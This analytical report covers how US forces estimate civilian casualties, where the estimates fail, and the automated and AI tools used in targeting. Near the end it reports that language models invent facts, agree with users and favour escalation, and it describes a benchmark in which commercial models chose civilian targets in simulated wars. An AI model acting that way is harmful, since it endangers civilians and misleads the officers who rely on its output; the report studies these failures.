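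The opposing argument is that commanders come to treat a limit on their authority as permission to use all of it. Dorsey argues that the cutoff turns civilian harm into a "numerical tolerance", below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval or further steps to ensure that it is legal. She worries that a fixed number will displace the case-by-case judgement that the law requires. Her account is too strong as a description of American doctrine, because the Joint Chiefs require a proportionality judgement whether expected casualties are above or below the cutoff. But Gersten's account of the Central Command conference gives some support to her worry about practice, because it presents the number as a way to end an argument with lawyers. Some critics went further and called the cutoff a war crime, but *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* (Graham, 2018) rejects that charge.

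Gersten's experience under Austin is the most specific public evidence of what referral achieved, and it makes the cutoff look like a formality. If every request succeeded, referral did not stop any of those strikes. Austin also usually returned the judgement to the officer who had asked for help with it.

But his account leaves out the strikes for which nobody made a request. Officers may have asked only when they expected approval. Others may have chosen a smaller bomb or waited until night because they did not want to wake a general. If the cutoff worked this way, there would be no refusals to count. Gersten said that discussion could take hours when there was time for it. That delay hinders the attacker and perhaps benefits people near the target.

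The Pentagon has not published how many strikes staff referred to a higher authority under each cutoff value, how many that authority refused, or how many staff redesigned to stay below the cutoff. These figures would help settle the dispute. Without them, the most we can conclude is that a cutoff's effect depends on its value. At zero, almost any strike with expected casualties needs a second decision, so the cutoff mainly serves to require review. At 30, an officer can approve a great deal of expected harm without a second decision.

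### Why a cutoff per strike does not limit a campaign

The cutoff applies to one target at a time. The 2015 method has no step that adds up the estimates for different targets, so a long series of strikes can proceed without a referral however large the combined estimate becomes.

Suppose that the cutoff is 10 and a force carries out 100 strikes, each with an estimate of nine. No strike exceeds the cutoff. The expected total is:

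100 × 9 = 900 casualties

The cutoff does place a ceiling on what officers can approve without referral, but that ceiling rises with the number of strikes:

largest expected total without referral = number of strikes × cutoff

With a cutoff of 10, the ceiling across 100 strikes is 1,000 casualties. If the cutoff falls to 5 but the number of strikes doubles, the ceiling is still 1,000.

A lower cutoff can change who decides without changing the outcome. The table assumes that every referred strike is approved, as Gersten said his were.

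| Strikes | Estimate for each | Cutoff | Referrals | Expected casualties |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 900 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 | 100 | 900 |
| 50 | 18 | 10 | 50 | 900 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 400 |

The last row has less than half the expected casualties of the first, yet it produces ten referrals and the first produces none. A senior official who saw only the referred strikes would therefore see the most dangerous individual attacks but miss the harm that builds up from many smaller ones.

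Even a low cutoff can allow many expected casualties over a large campaign. Crawford (2016), writing for the Boston radio station WBUR, counted about 7,400 US airstrikes in Iraq and Syria by January 2016. A cutoff of one per strike would have allowed up to about 7,400 expected casualties without a referral. That total is a hypothetical maximum. The cutoff for most targets was zero at the time, and the United States had acknowledged 15 civilian deaths, a figure that others disputed.

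The pace of a campaign matters as much as the cutoff. Dorsey's main concern about AI-based decision-support systems is the speed and scale they bring to targeting. If such a system helped a force go from 10 strikes a day to 50, each with an estimate of nine civilian casualties, the expected casualties would rise from 90 a day to 450. With a cutoff of 10, the same officer could still approve every strike. These totals do not show that any of the strikes would be unlawful, since each might be proportionate to its own military advantage.

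## How accurate are the estimates, and what does error do at a cutoff?

No public study appears to measure how closely American casualty estimates match the actual casualties from strikes. The available evidence is indirect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list what their method omits, researchers and journalists have reviewed strikes that harmed civilians, and official inquiries have described a few of those strikes in detail.

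### What the method omits

Under the 2015 method, analysts assume that weapons and their guidance systems will work as designed. They add no margin for a bomb that malfunctions or a pilot who changes the planned delivery. The allowance for aiming error does not compensate for this omission, because it covers only 90 percent of cases even when everything works.

Besides unpredictable passers-by, analysts leave out secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off fuel or stored weapons. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nobody can consistently measure or predict the harm from these explosions, so commanders have to keep the added risk in mind. In the rocket case, the estimate of two casualties for the smaller bomb leaves out the chance that the rockets explode, which could destroy the house.

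The estimates also omit some physical effects. Analysts use radii calculated for soft soil and rolling ground, but the true radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground. The Joint Chiefs admit that nobody has characterised the debris a blast throws out, although US forces have seen it endanger civilians.

Some assumptions raise the estimate instead, such as the rounded-up radii and the standard maximum densities. The Joint Chiefs call the overall result conservative, meaning it should tend to overstate the risk. Whether it does depends on how often the omitted events happen, and the Joint Chiefs publish no figures on that.

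The Joint Chiefs write in a footnote to the five basic questions that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to feedback from operations. If so, most of these incidents begin with a mistake made before the analyst measures any distance.

### Errors in the model and errors in the inputs

A model error would remain even if the analyst knew every relevant fact about the place. Suppose that six people are asleep in the house beside the workshop, as the density table implied, and the smaller bomb injures all six, although the estimate was two. One such result could be bad luck, because the estimate is an average and a single strike may hurt nobody or several people. If it kept happening in similar strikes, the casualty factor of 0.25 would be too low.

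An input error is wrong data entered into a sound formula. If relatives have come to stay and 12 people are asleep in the house, the estimate for the large bomb is still six when it should be 12.

The casualty formula cannot detect misidentification, which is an error in its inputs. If the workshop is really a bakery, the analyst may correctly forecast the harm to the neighbours, but the total will omit the people inside because the analyst did not count them as civilians.

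*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on several thousand incidents of civilian harm studied by CNA, a US research organisation. It points out that a precision weapon does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target. It also describes errors that arise after the initial information was correct. Vehicles may arrive at a building after the analyst has finished the estimate, or a crew following a threatening car may lose it in traffic and start following a civilian one. More weapons testing could correct a model error but would not prevent any of these mistakes.

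### What the reviews found

The direct way to test the method is to compare many estimates with the casualties that followed. In 2018, Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* stated that nobody had done this for the formal process. Its co-author, Larry Lewis of CNA, had helped write a Joint Staff study that called for such a comparison in 2010. He later told Defense Daily that the work had no dedicated funding and no office to promote it.

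In the 2018 article, Lewis allowed that calibration might also reveal situations in which the estimates are too high, which would give commanders more freedom to act. But he told Defense Daily that strikes on structures systematically cause casualties that nobody anticipated when the strikes were approved.

McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) report in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* that since 2019 US commanders have had to order a collateral damage assessment, previously optional, after a strike. Analysts compare the damage with the earlier estimate. No compilation of the results appears to be public.

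Congress required the study by McNerney and colleagues, who worked for the research organisation RAND with help from CNA. They interviewed more than 80 officials, military personnel and staff of non-governmental organisations, and examined casualty assessments, investigations and strike data. They studied how the Defense Department counts and responds to civilian harm, so they did not calculate an average forecasting error. For assessing accuracy, their study mainly shows how unreliable the casualty counts would be in any comparison with the estimates.

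The most detailed public evidence on causes comes from *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a *New York Times* investigation. Through information requests and lawsuits, the newspaper obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports as credible. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact place of impact along with survivors and witnesses.

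| Factor in the harm | In the military's records | At the sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents; nearly a third of casualties |
| Civilians not detected | About a fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases; nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| People who entered the area after the weapon's release | More than half of cases; 10% of casualties | Not given |

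The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one strike can have several causes. The first two rows cover errors in the inputs, and the last two cover events that the method omits. Passers-by appear in many cases but account for few casualties, whereas a secondary explosion or a building that nobody noticed was full can kill dozens.

The 4 percent figure seems to contradict the footnote in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed most incidents to misidentification. Lewis and a colleague had offered an explanation in a dissenting note to a 2018 Joint Staff study, which Khan quotes. They expected US reports to systematically undercount misidentification when few troops were on the ground. This is plausible because an analyst who mistakes a farmer for a fighter will probably record a dead fighter unless someone visits the site.

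Khan also explains how surveillance missed people. Analysts sometimes ruled out civilians after a scan as short as 11 seconds, and a camera overhead cannot see through roofs, foliage or the tarpaulins over market stalls. Neighbours often crowded into one house for safety, so an analyst who used the density for an ordinary family home would have overestimated the number of people in the empty houses and badly underestimated the number in the full one. Officials sometimes assumed instead that residents would leave their homes when they heard aircraft.

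These findings do not give an error rate for all strikes, because the reporters started from reports of harm, and a strike that killed many people leaves more witnesses to find. The reviews are also not fully independent, since Lewis co-wrote the RAND assessment and was an important source for Khan.

An earlier ground survey came closer to a general rate. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. According to Common Dreams (2017), they found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Khan told Democracy Now! (2017) that the coalition had admitted to civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about 0.6 percent. The survey does not include the estimates made before the strikes. But if most of these strikes went ahead under the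 zero cutoff that applied until late 2016, many of the deaths were probably not forecast.

### Why unrecorded deaths bias the comparison

Checking the estimates requires a count of actual casualties, and the military's counts tend to be low. Suppose 100 strikes are each estimated to cause one casualty, but together they cause 200. If reviewers record only half of those casualties, the recorded total will match the forecast of 100, even though the forecast was half the true number.

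The real gaps can be larger. McNerney and colleagues report that the official count of civilians killed by US operations in Syria in 2019 was 21, while outside estimates ranged from 490 to 1,118. For Afghanistan that year, the official count was 108 and the United Nations counted 559. The outside figures also have weaknesses, because organisations that rely on local and social media cannot see the military's strike records.

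One reason for the gaps is that reviewers often rely on aerial video, which cannot show bodies under a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of 21 cases in Afghanistan in 2010 in which ground investigators found civilian casualties. Reviews of aerial video had missed them in 19. These were selected cases, so the figure is not a miss rate for all strikes, but any review that relies on aerial video has the same limitation.

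The undercount is therefore uneven. McNerney and colleagues report that military sources helped identify 168 of 191 credible incidents in the campaign against the Islamic State, yet outside reports supplied 58 percent of the casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Military sources were good at detecting harm to a few people in the open or in vehicles, but poor at detecting it inside buildings, where more people tend to die. Level 5 casualty estimates mostly concern people in buildings, so the record of outcomes is weakest for the strikes that matter most in testing those estimates.

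Poor records add to the problem. Staff typed some strike logs by hand, and when the military replaced the system that stored strike video, one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, says reviewers dropped a report of about 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha because they could not find the place, which Google Maps listed as "Sihah".

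The official standard for accepting a report of civilian harm is that the harm is "more likely than not", which officials interpret as a probability of 51 percent. McNerney and colleagues found that reviewers often required more than that, rejecting reports when the military's own images showed no casualties. Reviewers rejected reports of civilian deaths from a March 2017 strike on a school near Raqqa for this reason. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission later interviewed local people and found that civilians had been living there.

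A strike in Mosul on 6 January 2017 shows how missed deaths can make a wrong estimate look accurate. According to Khan, the staff had planned the strike in advance and expected no civilian casualties. Afterwards the military reviewed 82 seconds of video, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report of harm, so its finding matched the forecast of zero. In fact 16 civilians had died, and the Pentagon acknowledged this only in September 2020, after years of inquiries from the newspaper.

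There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the casualty files cover only strikes after which someone suspected or reported harm. A strike with an estimate of five that hurts nobody is unlikely to have a file, so the files contain few overestimates. They can show that large underestimates occur, and often why, but not the average error across all strikes.

### Hawija, Mosul and Kabul

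On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The Dutch would carry out only strikes with an expected civilian toll of zero. US staff planned the attack, and Khan reports that they changed the weapons until their model gave that result. The bombs set off the explosives in the factory, and the shock wave reached more than 750 feet (about 230 metres). A military investigation found that as many as 70 people had died.

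The estimate of zero covered only the direct effects of the bombs. It excluded the largest danger, the factory's contents, because the method omits them even when the target is known to be full of explosives. Planners also wrongly assessed the nearest object of concern as a shed, when displaced families had moved into abandoned houses in the industrial district. If the staff had counted those families, they might have needed another plan, but the estimate would still have excluded the explosion of the factory's contents, which did most of the damage.

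On 17 March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers in west Mosul killed more than 100 civilians. The main error was a failure to detect people in the targeted building. The approving officer, Brigadier General John Richardson, said planners made no informal estimate just before the strike because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops within 65 metres of the building, and because observation of civilian life in the area had suggested that few or no civilians were inside. Defense Daily, which reported on the investigation file, wrote that bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days.

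The strike also caused a secondary explosion, but according to the investigating officer, a correct count of the people inside would have been enough to stop the strike. John Emery, a scholar who has written about casualty estimation software, told Defense Daily that the military had assumed away a risk that was foreseeable from its own earlier assessment and the logic of urban warfare. The file contains conflicting accounts of whether staff had warned of a high risk to civilians.

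In Kabul on 29 August 2021, the staff misidentified the target itself. A US drone strike killed ten members of one family, seven of them children. American officials said it had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. The Express Tribune's *Study faults US military on civilian casualties* notes that the Pentagon's first assessment was that the strike had killed militants preparing to attack US troops. GIJN recounts that reporters began to uncover the mistake when they found security-camera video of events before the strike.

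It is unclear what casualty estimate, if any, the staff made for the Kabul strike. The central mistake was believing that the driver was a bomber. A careful count of bystanders would not have corrected it, because an analyst who believed this would not have counted him as a civilian. A spokesman for Central Command later cited the strike as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs.

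### A noisy estimate at a fixed cutoff

The strikes in Hawija and Mosul involved enormous errors, but even a moderate error can change who approves a strike. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a planned strike has a true expected toll of 14 civilian casualties, and the cutoff is 10. A perfect estimate would send the decision to a higher authority. The actual estimate contains a random error, which follows a log-normal distribution. This means that the error multiplies the true value instead of adding to it, so an estimate of half the truth is as far off as one of double. In logarithms:

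ln(estimate) = ln(14) + error

The error has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of estimates then fall between 8.5 and 23, and half are below 14. To find how often an estimate is at or below the cutoff, measure the distance from 14 to 10 in standard deviations:

(ln 10 − ln 14) ÷ 0.5 = −0.67

A normally distributed error is at least that far below its average about 25 percent of the time, so about one in four strikes that should go to a higher authority would stay with the local commander. Rounding up to a whole number doesn't change this, because an estimate of 9.3 becomes 10, which is still within the local commander's limit.

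Errors in the other direction are about as common but have different consequences. If the true expected toll is seven, the estimate will exceed 10 about 24 percent of the time. The higher authority then reviews a strike that did not need referral, or the staff check their work and look for a less harmful plan. When an estimate is too low, the cutoff does not trigger a second review.

### Rerunning an estimate until it passes

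Suppose the first estimate is 17 and the staff redo it. They have some legitimate grounds, because the method leaves room for judgement. They can treat nearby buildings separately instead of assuming the weakest construction for all of them, decide that a wall shields part of a house, or replace the density table with a local observation. In the example, each attempt has its own independent error, and the plan and its true expected toll of 14 do not change.

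The chance that all five estimates exceed 10 is about 0.75⁵, or 24 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 76 percent.

| Independent estimates | Chance that the lowest is 10 or less |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 94% |

If the staff keep going until an estimate passes, they will need four attempts on average, and the estimate they report will average about 7.6, a little over half the true value. This can happen even if every estimate is honest, because discarding the high estimates and stopping at the first low one selects for underestimates.

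The bias comes from how the staff select an estimate, not from making several. If they committed in advance to using the median of five estimates, a strike with a true expected toll of 14 would pass only about 10 percent of the time, which is safer than relying on a single estimate.

Unlike rerunning the estimate, changing the plan can lower the true toll, for example through a smaller bomb or a better fuze. However, the same selection can occur when planners compare five designs and choose the one with the lowest estimate. They may have found the least harmful design, the one whose toll is most underestimated, or some of both. At Hawija, the planners kept changing the weapons until the model showed zero deaths. Their changes may well have reduced the danger from the bombs, but the estimate of zero left out the danger from the factory.

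### When the errors are shared

Five estimates are rarely independent. The analysts may all use the same density table, the same old image and the same report that a building is empty. If one of these is wrong, it shifts every estimate in the same direction, so another attempt is less likely to produce a lower number than it would be if the estimates were independent.

In the example, the chance that at least one of five estimates passes falls from 76 percent to about 57 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 43 percent if the correlation is 0.8. If the errors are identical, all five estimates are the same and the chance is 25 percent, as it would be with only one estimate.

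Correlation between repeated estimates weakens the effect of rerunning them, but it does not make them more accurate. It also makes repetition a poor check. Five analysts who all wrongly believe a building is empty will each estimate zero civilian casualties, and a commander may take their agreement as confirmation.

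## What do automated tools compute, and what do they show the operator?

Military targeting software consists of separate programs that do at least five different jobs, though press reports often describe it as a single AI that takes in video and produces targets. Some of these jobs need no AI. For example, a program can calculate a bomb's damage radius with fixed formulas. Drafting a legal rationale is more likely to involve a language model, the technology behind chatbots, which generates text from patterns in its training data.

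| Job | Usual method | Data it needs | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating weapon effects | Fixed formulas, based on statistics from weapons tests | Weapon, fuze, aimpoint, nearby buildings | Leaves out an effect, such as a secondary explosion |
| Estimating how many people are present | Statistical density tables; sometimes machine learning on video | Building type, floor area and time of day, or recent images | Treats an unusual house as typical, or misses people under a roof |
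| Checking for protected places | Fixed rule: search within a set distance | Lists of schools, hospitals and similar places | Finds nothing because a record is missing or old |
| Finding and ranking targets | Machine learning to find them; scoring rules or a language model to rank them | Labelled training images, sensor feeds, the commander's priorities | Misses or mislabels objects, especially in unfamiliar conditions |
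| Drafting a recommendation or legal rationale | Language model | Documents, orders and the output of other tools | Produces fluent text with invented or outdated facts |

One product may do several of these jobs, and the output of one job often becomes the input to another.

### Weapon effects and head counts

Models of collateral damage from physical attacks have traditionally used probability and simulation, according to Maathuis and Cools (2025) in *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations*. In the American method, most of the difficult modelling of weapon effects takes place in advance and the reference tables contain the results, so the analyst's software only has to look up a radius, measure distances and do the arithmetic. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone with the tables can check it by hand.

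The outline of the 2009 course for analysts does not show what its software "wizard" displayed. A military could accredit such a program by comparing its answers with the tables. Accreditation would then cover the program's arithmetic, but not the accuracy of what an analyst enters about a particular street.

Fixed rules are easy to audit but can be crude. Maathuis and Cools propose a set of them for attacks on an enemy's AI systems. Under one rule, if the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe", the output is a call for measures to reduce harm. A reviewer can trace that output to the two values, but at a probability of 0.74 the same rule produces nothing. The model's only published trial used one invented scenario.

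American analysts normally use the density tables to estimate how many people are present. Machine learning software can instead count people in a recent image. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the Pentagon's main AI platform can largely automate this counting, but it does not describe any link from the count to the casualty formula.

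An automated count misses anyone indoors, and software that recognises a person may be unable to tell whether that person is a civilian. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, describes an early example in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The project's goal was to distinguish men, women and children in drone video, but the difference could be as little as three pixels. Microsoft found it too hard to train a model to recognise such fine categories, so it used only two, people and vehicles. Manson adds that the models have since improved.

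### Checking for protected places and people

Palantir, the American data-analytics company that builds much of this software, has a tool called the Collateral Concern Check, which checks whether a proposed target is near a protected place. The main public description, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, reports what Palantir's engineers said and demonstrated at a trade exhibition, so what follows is the vendor's account.

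The check is a radial search, in which the software draws a circle around the target's position and looks for matching entries in a set of databases. The software always searches the no-strike list. The military customer chooses any other databases, the radius, and how many checks to require during the targeting process. The search therefore follows a fixed rule and needs no machine learning.

If the customer sets a search radius of 100 metres, the search will not return a hospital 110 metres away, even if the planned weapon could reach it. An empty result can mean either that there is no protected place nearby or that nobody has recorded one.

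Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the no-strike list can be out of date. They suggest adding phone location data, social media posts, and reports from journalists and aid workers. Much of this material is photographs, videos and documents that staff could not review in time, so the company proposes using AI. Its Target Workbench application can scan the material for signs of civilians and show each one to the user, who confirms or rejects it. Later checks can then use the confirmed findings. The magazine gives no figures on how many civilians the software finds or misses.

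Athena AI, an Australian system made by a company of the same name, searches the camera image instead of a list of places. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) contains the fullest public description of the system. Bornstein works for the company, so this too is partly a vendor's account.

Athena uses a machine-learning image classifier to look for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury. It then applies fixed rules, which the developers derived from a 70-page legal and ethical framework, and alerts the operator if the rules prohibit attacking a person or object. The developers started the design from scenarios supplied by a former military legal officer. They review the framework every six months based on the classifier's performance and any changes in the law.

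Athena AI makes larger claims in its marketing, where it lists faster strikes, less mental effort for operators and better compliance with the law of war among the product's benefits. Bornstein says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that the company tests its models in fog and rain and with partly hidden objects, and that the system allows a "wave-off", for example if a civilian enters the strike radius. Roberson and colleagues give no accuracy figures and describe testing and evaluation as still under way.

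An alert from Athena is more informative than the absence of one. If the classifier recognises a red cross on a vehicle, the operator has a reason to stop, but when it finds nothing, there may still be a family in an unmarked house that the camera cannot see into.

### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because the military was recording more footage than its analysts could watch. Palantir is the main software contractor for Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project. CSIS, which drew partly on unpublished Palantir documents, reports that US Central Command's version of the platform used 179 data sources in 2024, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals.

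The platform displays the output of computer vision, a form of machine learning that finds and labels objects in images. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, explains how such a model learns. Developers show it many labelled images, and training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the model's labels match the correct ones. The finished model can label only objects in categories the developers included, and its performance can fall quickly when real scenes differ from the training images.

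In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a target the AI has detected and sees which aircraft or other weapons could strike it. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks these options, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same platform.

That algorithm ranks ways of striking a target. Military Times reports that the platform also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a narrower role, saying that language models speed up the steps that lead to a quick decision but do not find targets by computer vision. However, according to CSIS, a former Maven technology chief told her that they can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns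 over time. A language model could therefore affect which places get attention without examining any images.

The published measures of Maven's success mostly concern output. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures of about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS also says the platform can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but its figures measure productivity and do not test that claim.

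Maven's role in estimating civilian harm is much less clear. CSIS says the interface includes information about civilian populations, but neither CSIS nor Military Times says that Maven calculates casualty estimates. Palantir's list of Maven's basic capabilities includes target management, planning and computer vision, but not collateral damage estimation. The list is not exhaustive, so an estimation tool may well exist within the platform or exchange data with it.

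### How often the detections are right

The few published accuracy figures are old and come from different tests. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The best-known figure comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, which cites Bloomberg's report, Maven identified objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

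| Date | System | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2017–18 | Maven | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus, from Manson's book |
| 2021 | Experimental US Air Force targeting AI | About 25% accurate in real conditions | A named general, quoted by Military Times |
| 2024 | Maven | About 60% overall; below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility | Pentagon data, cited by Military Times |

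Newer figures are hard to find, and Military Times was still citing the 2024 result in March 2026. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis, claims "high accuracy" for it in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the agency has created formal evaluation criteria and accredited two image-analysis models, one of them part of Maven. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell how often the accredited models are wrong.

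Pierson (2026), a former director of analysis at the agency, takes a more favourable view of the technology. In *Sensing the Threat*, she argues that computer vision is mature, that institutions are slow to adopt it, and that analysts treat its output as merely advisory even when models outperform people working alone. This is compatible with the 2024 figures if the tasks differ. Software may be better than a tired analyst at noticing changes across thousands of images, but worse at naming a particular vehicle.

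Pierson makes a similar distinction. She writes that for general analysis, it is often enough to know that an object is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian tank types that look alike. That takes detailed labelled images, which are hard to share under secrecy rules and become less useful as adversaries change their equipment. The approval process can also keep a model from being updated as conditions change.

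A single accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter most to civilians. In an invented example, a camera films 100 vehicles, of which five are military. The software flags 80 percent of the military vehicles and, by mistake, 10 percent of the civilian ones:

- military vehicles flagged: 5 × 0.8 = 4
- civilian vehicles flagged: 95 × 0.1 = 9.5
- share of flagged vehicles that are military: 4 ÷ 13.5 = 30 percent

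The software classifies 89.5 of the 100 vehicles correctly on average, so its makers could call it about 90 percent accurate. Yet 70 percent of the vehicles it flags are civilian. This result depends heavily on how rare military vehicles are in the scene, so a figure from a test range full of tanks may be a poor guide to performance on a city street. Military Times does not report what mix of objects the Pentagon's data covered, or how the 60 percent divides between missed objects and false alarms.

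Many systems attach a confidence score to each label. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 labels scored at 90 percent will be correct. The Air Force's experimental system of 2021 had a confidence of 90 percent, but only about 25 percent of its labels were correct. An operator would have expected 10 mistakes in 100 labels, when there were about 75. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, said the cause was training on the wrong data. Pierson notes that US intelligence agencies have little doctrine for handling confidence scores.

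Human analysts make mistakes too, and those in the 2024 data were wrong 16 percent of the time. Kraus also recounts a US raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no one watching the video had seen.

### Drafted recommendations and legal rationales

CSIS describes several tools in Maven that use language models. One answers questions about documents that users upload, another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff without programming skills build new functions. A 2023 Palantir demonstration showed planned features rather than a system in use at the time. In it, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions and receives proposed courses of action.

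There is less evidence that these tools draft legal rationales for strikes. Military Times states that Claude, within Maven, drafts a legal justification for each strike, but it cites no document or official for this. The only legal work CSIS describes is a language model helping staff apply the rules on what intelligence they may share with allies. Military Times' claim is plausible, because a language model can easily draft such a rationale, but it needs better support.

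Language models fail in ways that a radius table does not. Manson mentions that they invent facts, show bias and tend to agree with the person asking, and says several studies have found that they tend to recommend escalation. A draft can also be wrong because the target file is wrong. If a warehouse has become a clinic but the file still calls it a warehouse, the model can repeat the error in a clear, well-organised paragraph.

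The model behind these tools may also change. CSIS reports that Anthropic's models had powered Maven's language functions, but that in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove them after a dispute over limits on their use. Anthropic challenged the order in court. A replacement might make different mistakes, so tests of the earlier model would not establish how well the new one performs.

### What appears on the screen

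Published accounts describe parts of these displays, but seldom the details that would help someone judge an estimate.

| System | What accounts say it shows or produces | What they leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| US estimation method of 2015 | "Low" or "high", any restrictions, and whole-number casualty totals for day, night and special events | How current software presents these results |
| Maven Smart System | A map with white dots, yellow boxes around possible targets, and ways to strike them | Whether a casualty estimate or confidence score appears beside the target |
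| Collateral Concern Check | The results of a search within a chosen radius | Whether the user sees a pass or fail, or a list of places |
| Athena AI | Alerts, the probability of blast damage, the frontal area of people, and confidence levels | How it displays these values |

Manson told Democracy Now! that a dot on Maven's map includes information such as elevation, coordinates, what is there, and whether it is friendly or hostile. In another published description, blue outlines mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones. The colours make the map easy to read, but they can also make a doubtful classification look certain.

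The accounts mention a probability of damage for only one of the four tools, Athena. None mentions a range of possible casualties, such as "0 to 12" instead of "2", or says whether the screen shows the age of each building record. The 2015 rule on images more than 90 days old does not solve the problem of outdated records, because a new image does not update a building's label in the database, and a roof can look the same after the building's use has changed.

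### How an old record produces a low estimate

An error in one record can pass through all five jobs without any visible problem. In the rocket case, suppose another building, with 4,000 square feet of floor space, stands behind the workshop, entirely within the inner zone of the large bomb's hazard area. The database lists it as a warehouse, but it became a school several years ago. The density table gives daytime figures of 0.5 people per 1,000 square feet for a warehouse and 30 for a school. As before, these numbers are invented.

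The software calculates two casualties for the supposed warehouse:

(4,000 ÷ 1,000) × 0.5 × 1.0 = 2

The daytime estimate for the family house is also two, so the total is four. The cutoff is five, and the commander may approve the strike. With the correct record, the figure for the school alone would be 120:

(4,000 ÷ 1,000) × 30 × 1.0 = 120

The total would then be 122. In both calculations the radius, the floor area and the arithmetic are correct.

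The other tools may appear to confirm the lower number. A search of the no-strike list finds no school, because nobody added it. Computer vision detects no people outside while the children are in class. A language model's summary of these results then lists no known protected places nearby. An officer would see several reassuring outputs, none of which contains independent evidence about what happens inside the building.

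Even a small doubt about the record should have a large effect on the estimate. If there is a 1 percent chance that the building is a school, the expected number of casualties is:

(0.99 × 4) + (0.01 × 122) = 5.18

This rounds up to six, which is above the cutoff. The 2015 method's formula has no term for the chance that a building record is wrong, so the analyst would report four.

Outdated information of this kind reportedly led to the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, although the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says it is unclear whether AI played a part.

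### A test of language models on targeting

A language model that recommends courses of action could recommend an unlawful target. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested three commercial models for this risk: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. The Pentagon's interest in using such models for planning motivated the study. One example of that interest is Thunderforge, a project to build software that drafts operations plans and orders.

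Each simulation placed six fictional nations in an air conflict. One language model played all six for 14 turns, and each nation took three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike, five each against military, dual-use and civilian targets. Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and ran each model ten times per region, for a total of 90 simulations.

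The benchmark counts strikes on civilian targets, which appear to violate the legal duty to distinguish civilians from military objectives. It counts strikes on dual-use targets separately, because those can be lawful. It gives every civilian or dual-use target a "simulated non-combatant casualty value", the average death toll of three real attacks on similar places. The value is 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Drinkall reports the average value of the targets each model chose and the average of the highest value in each run.

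| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | Average casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
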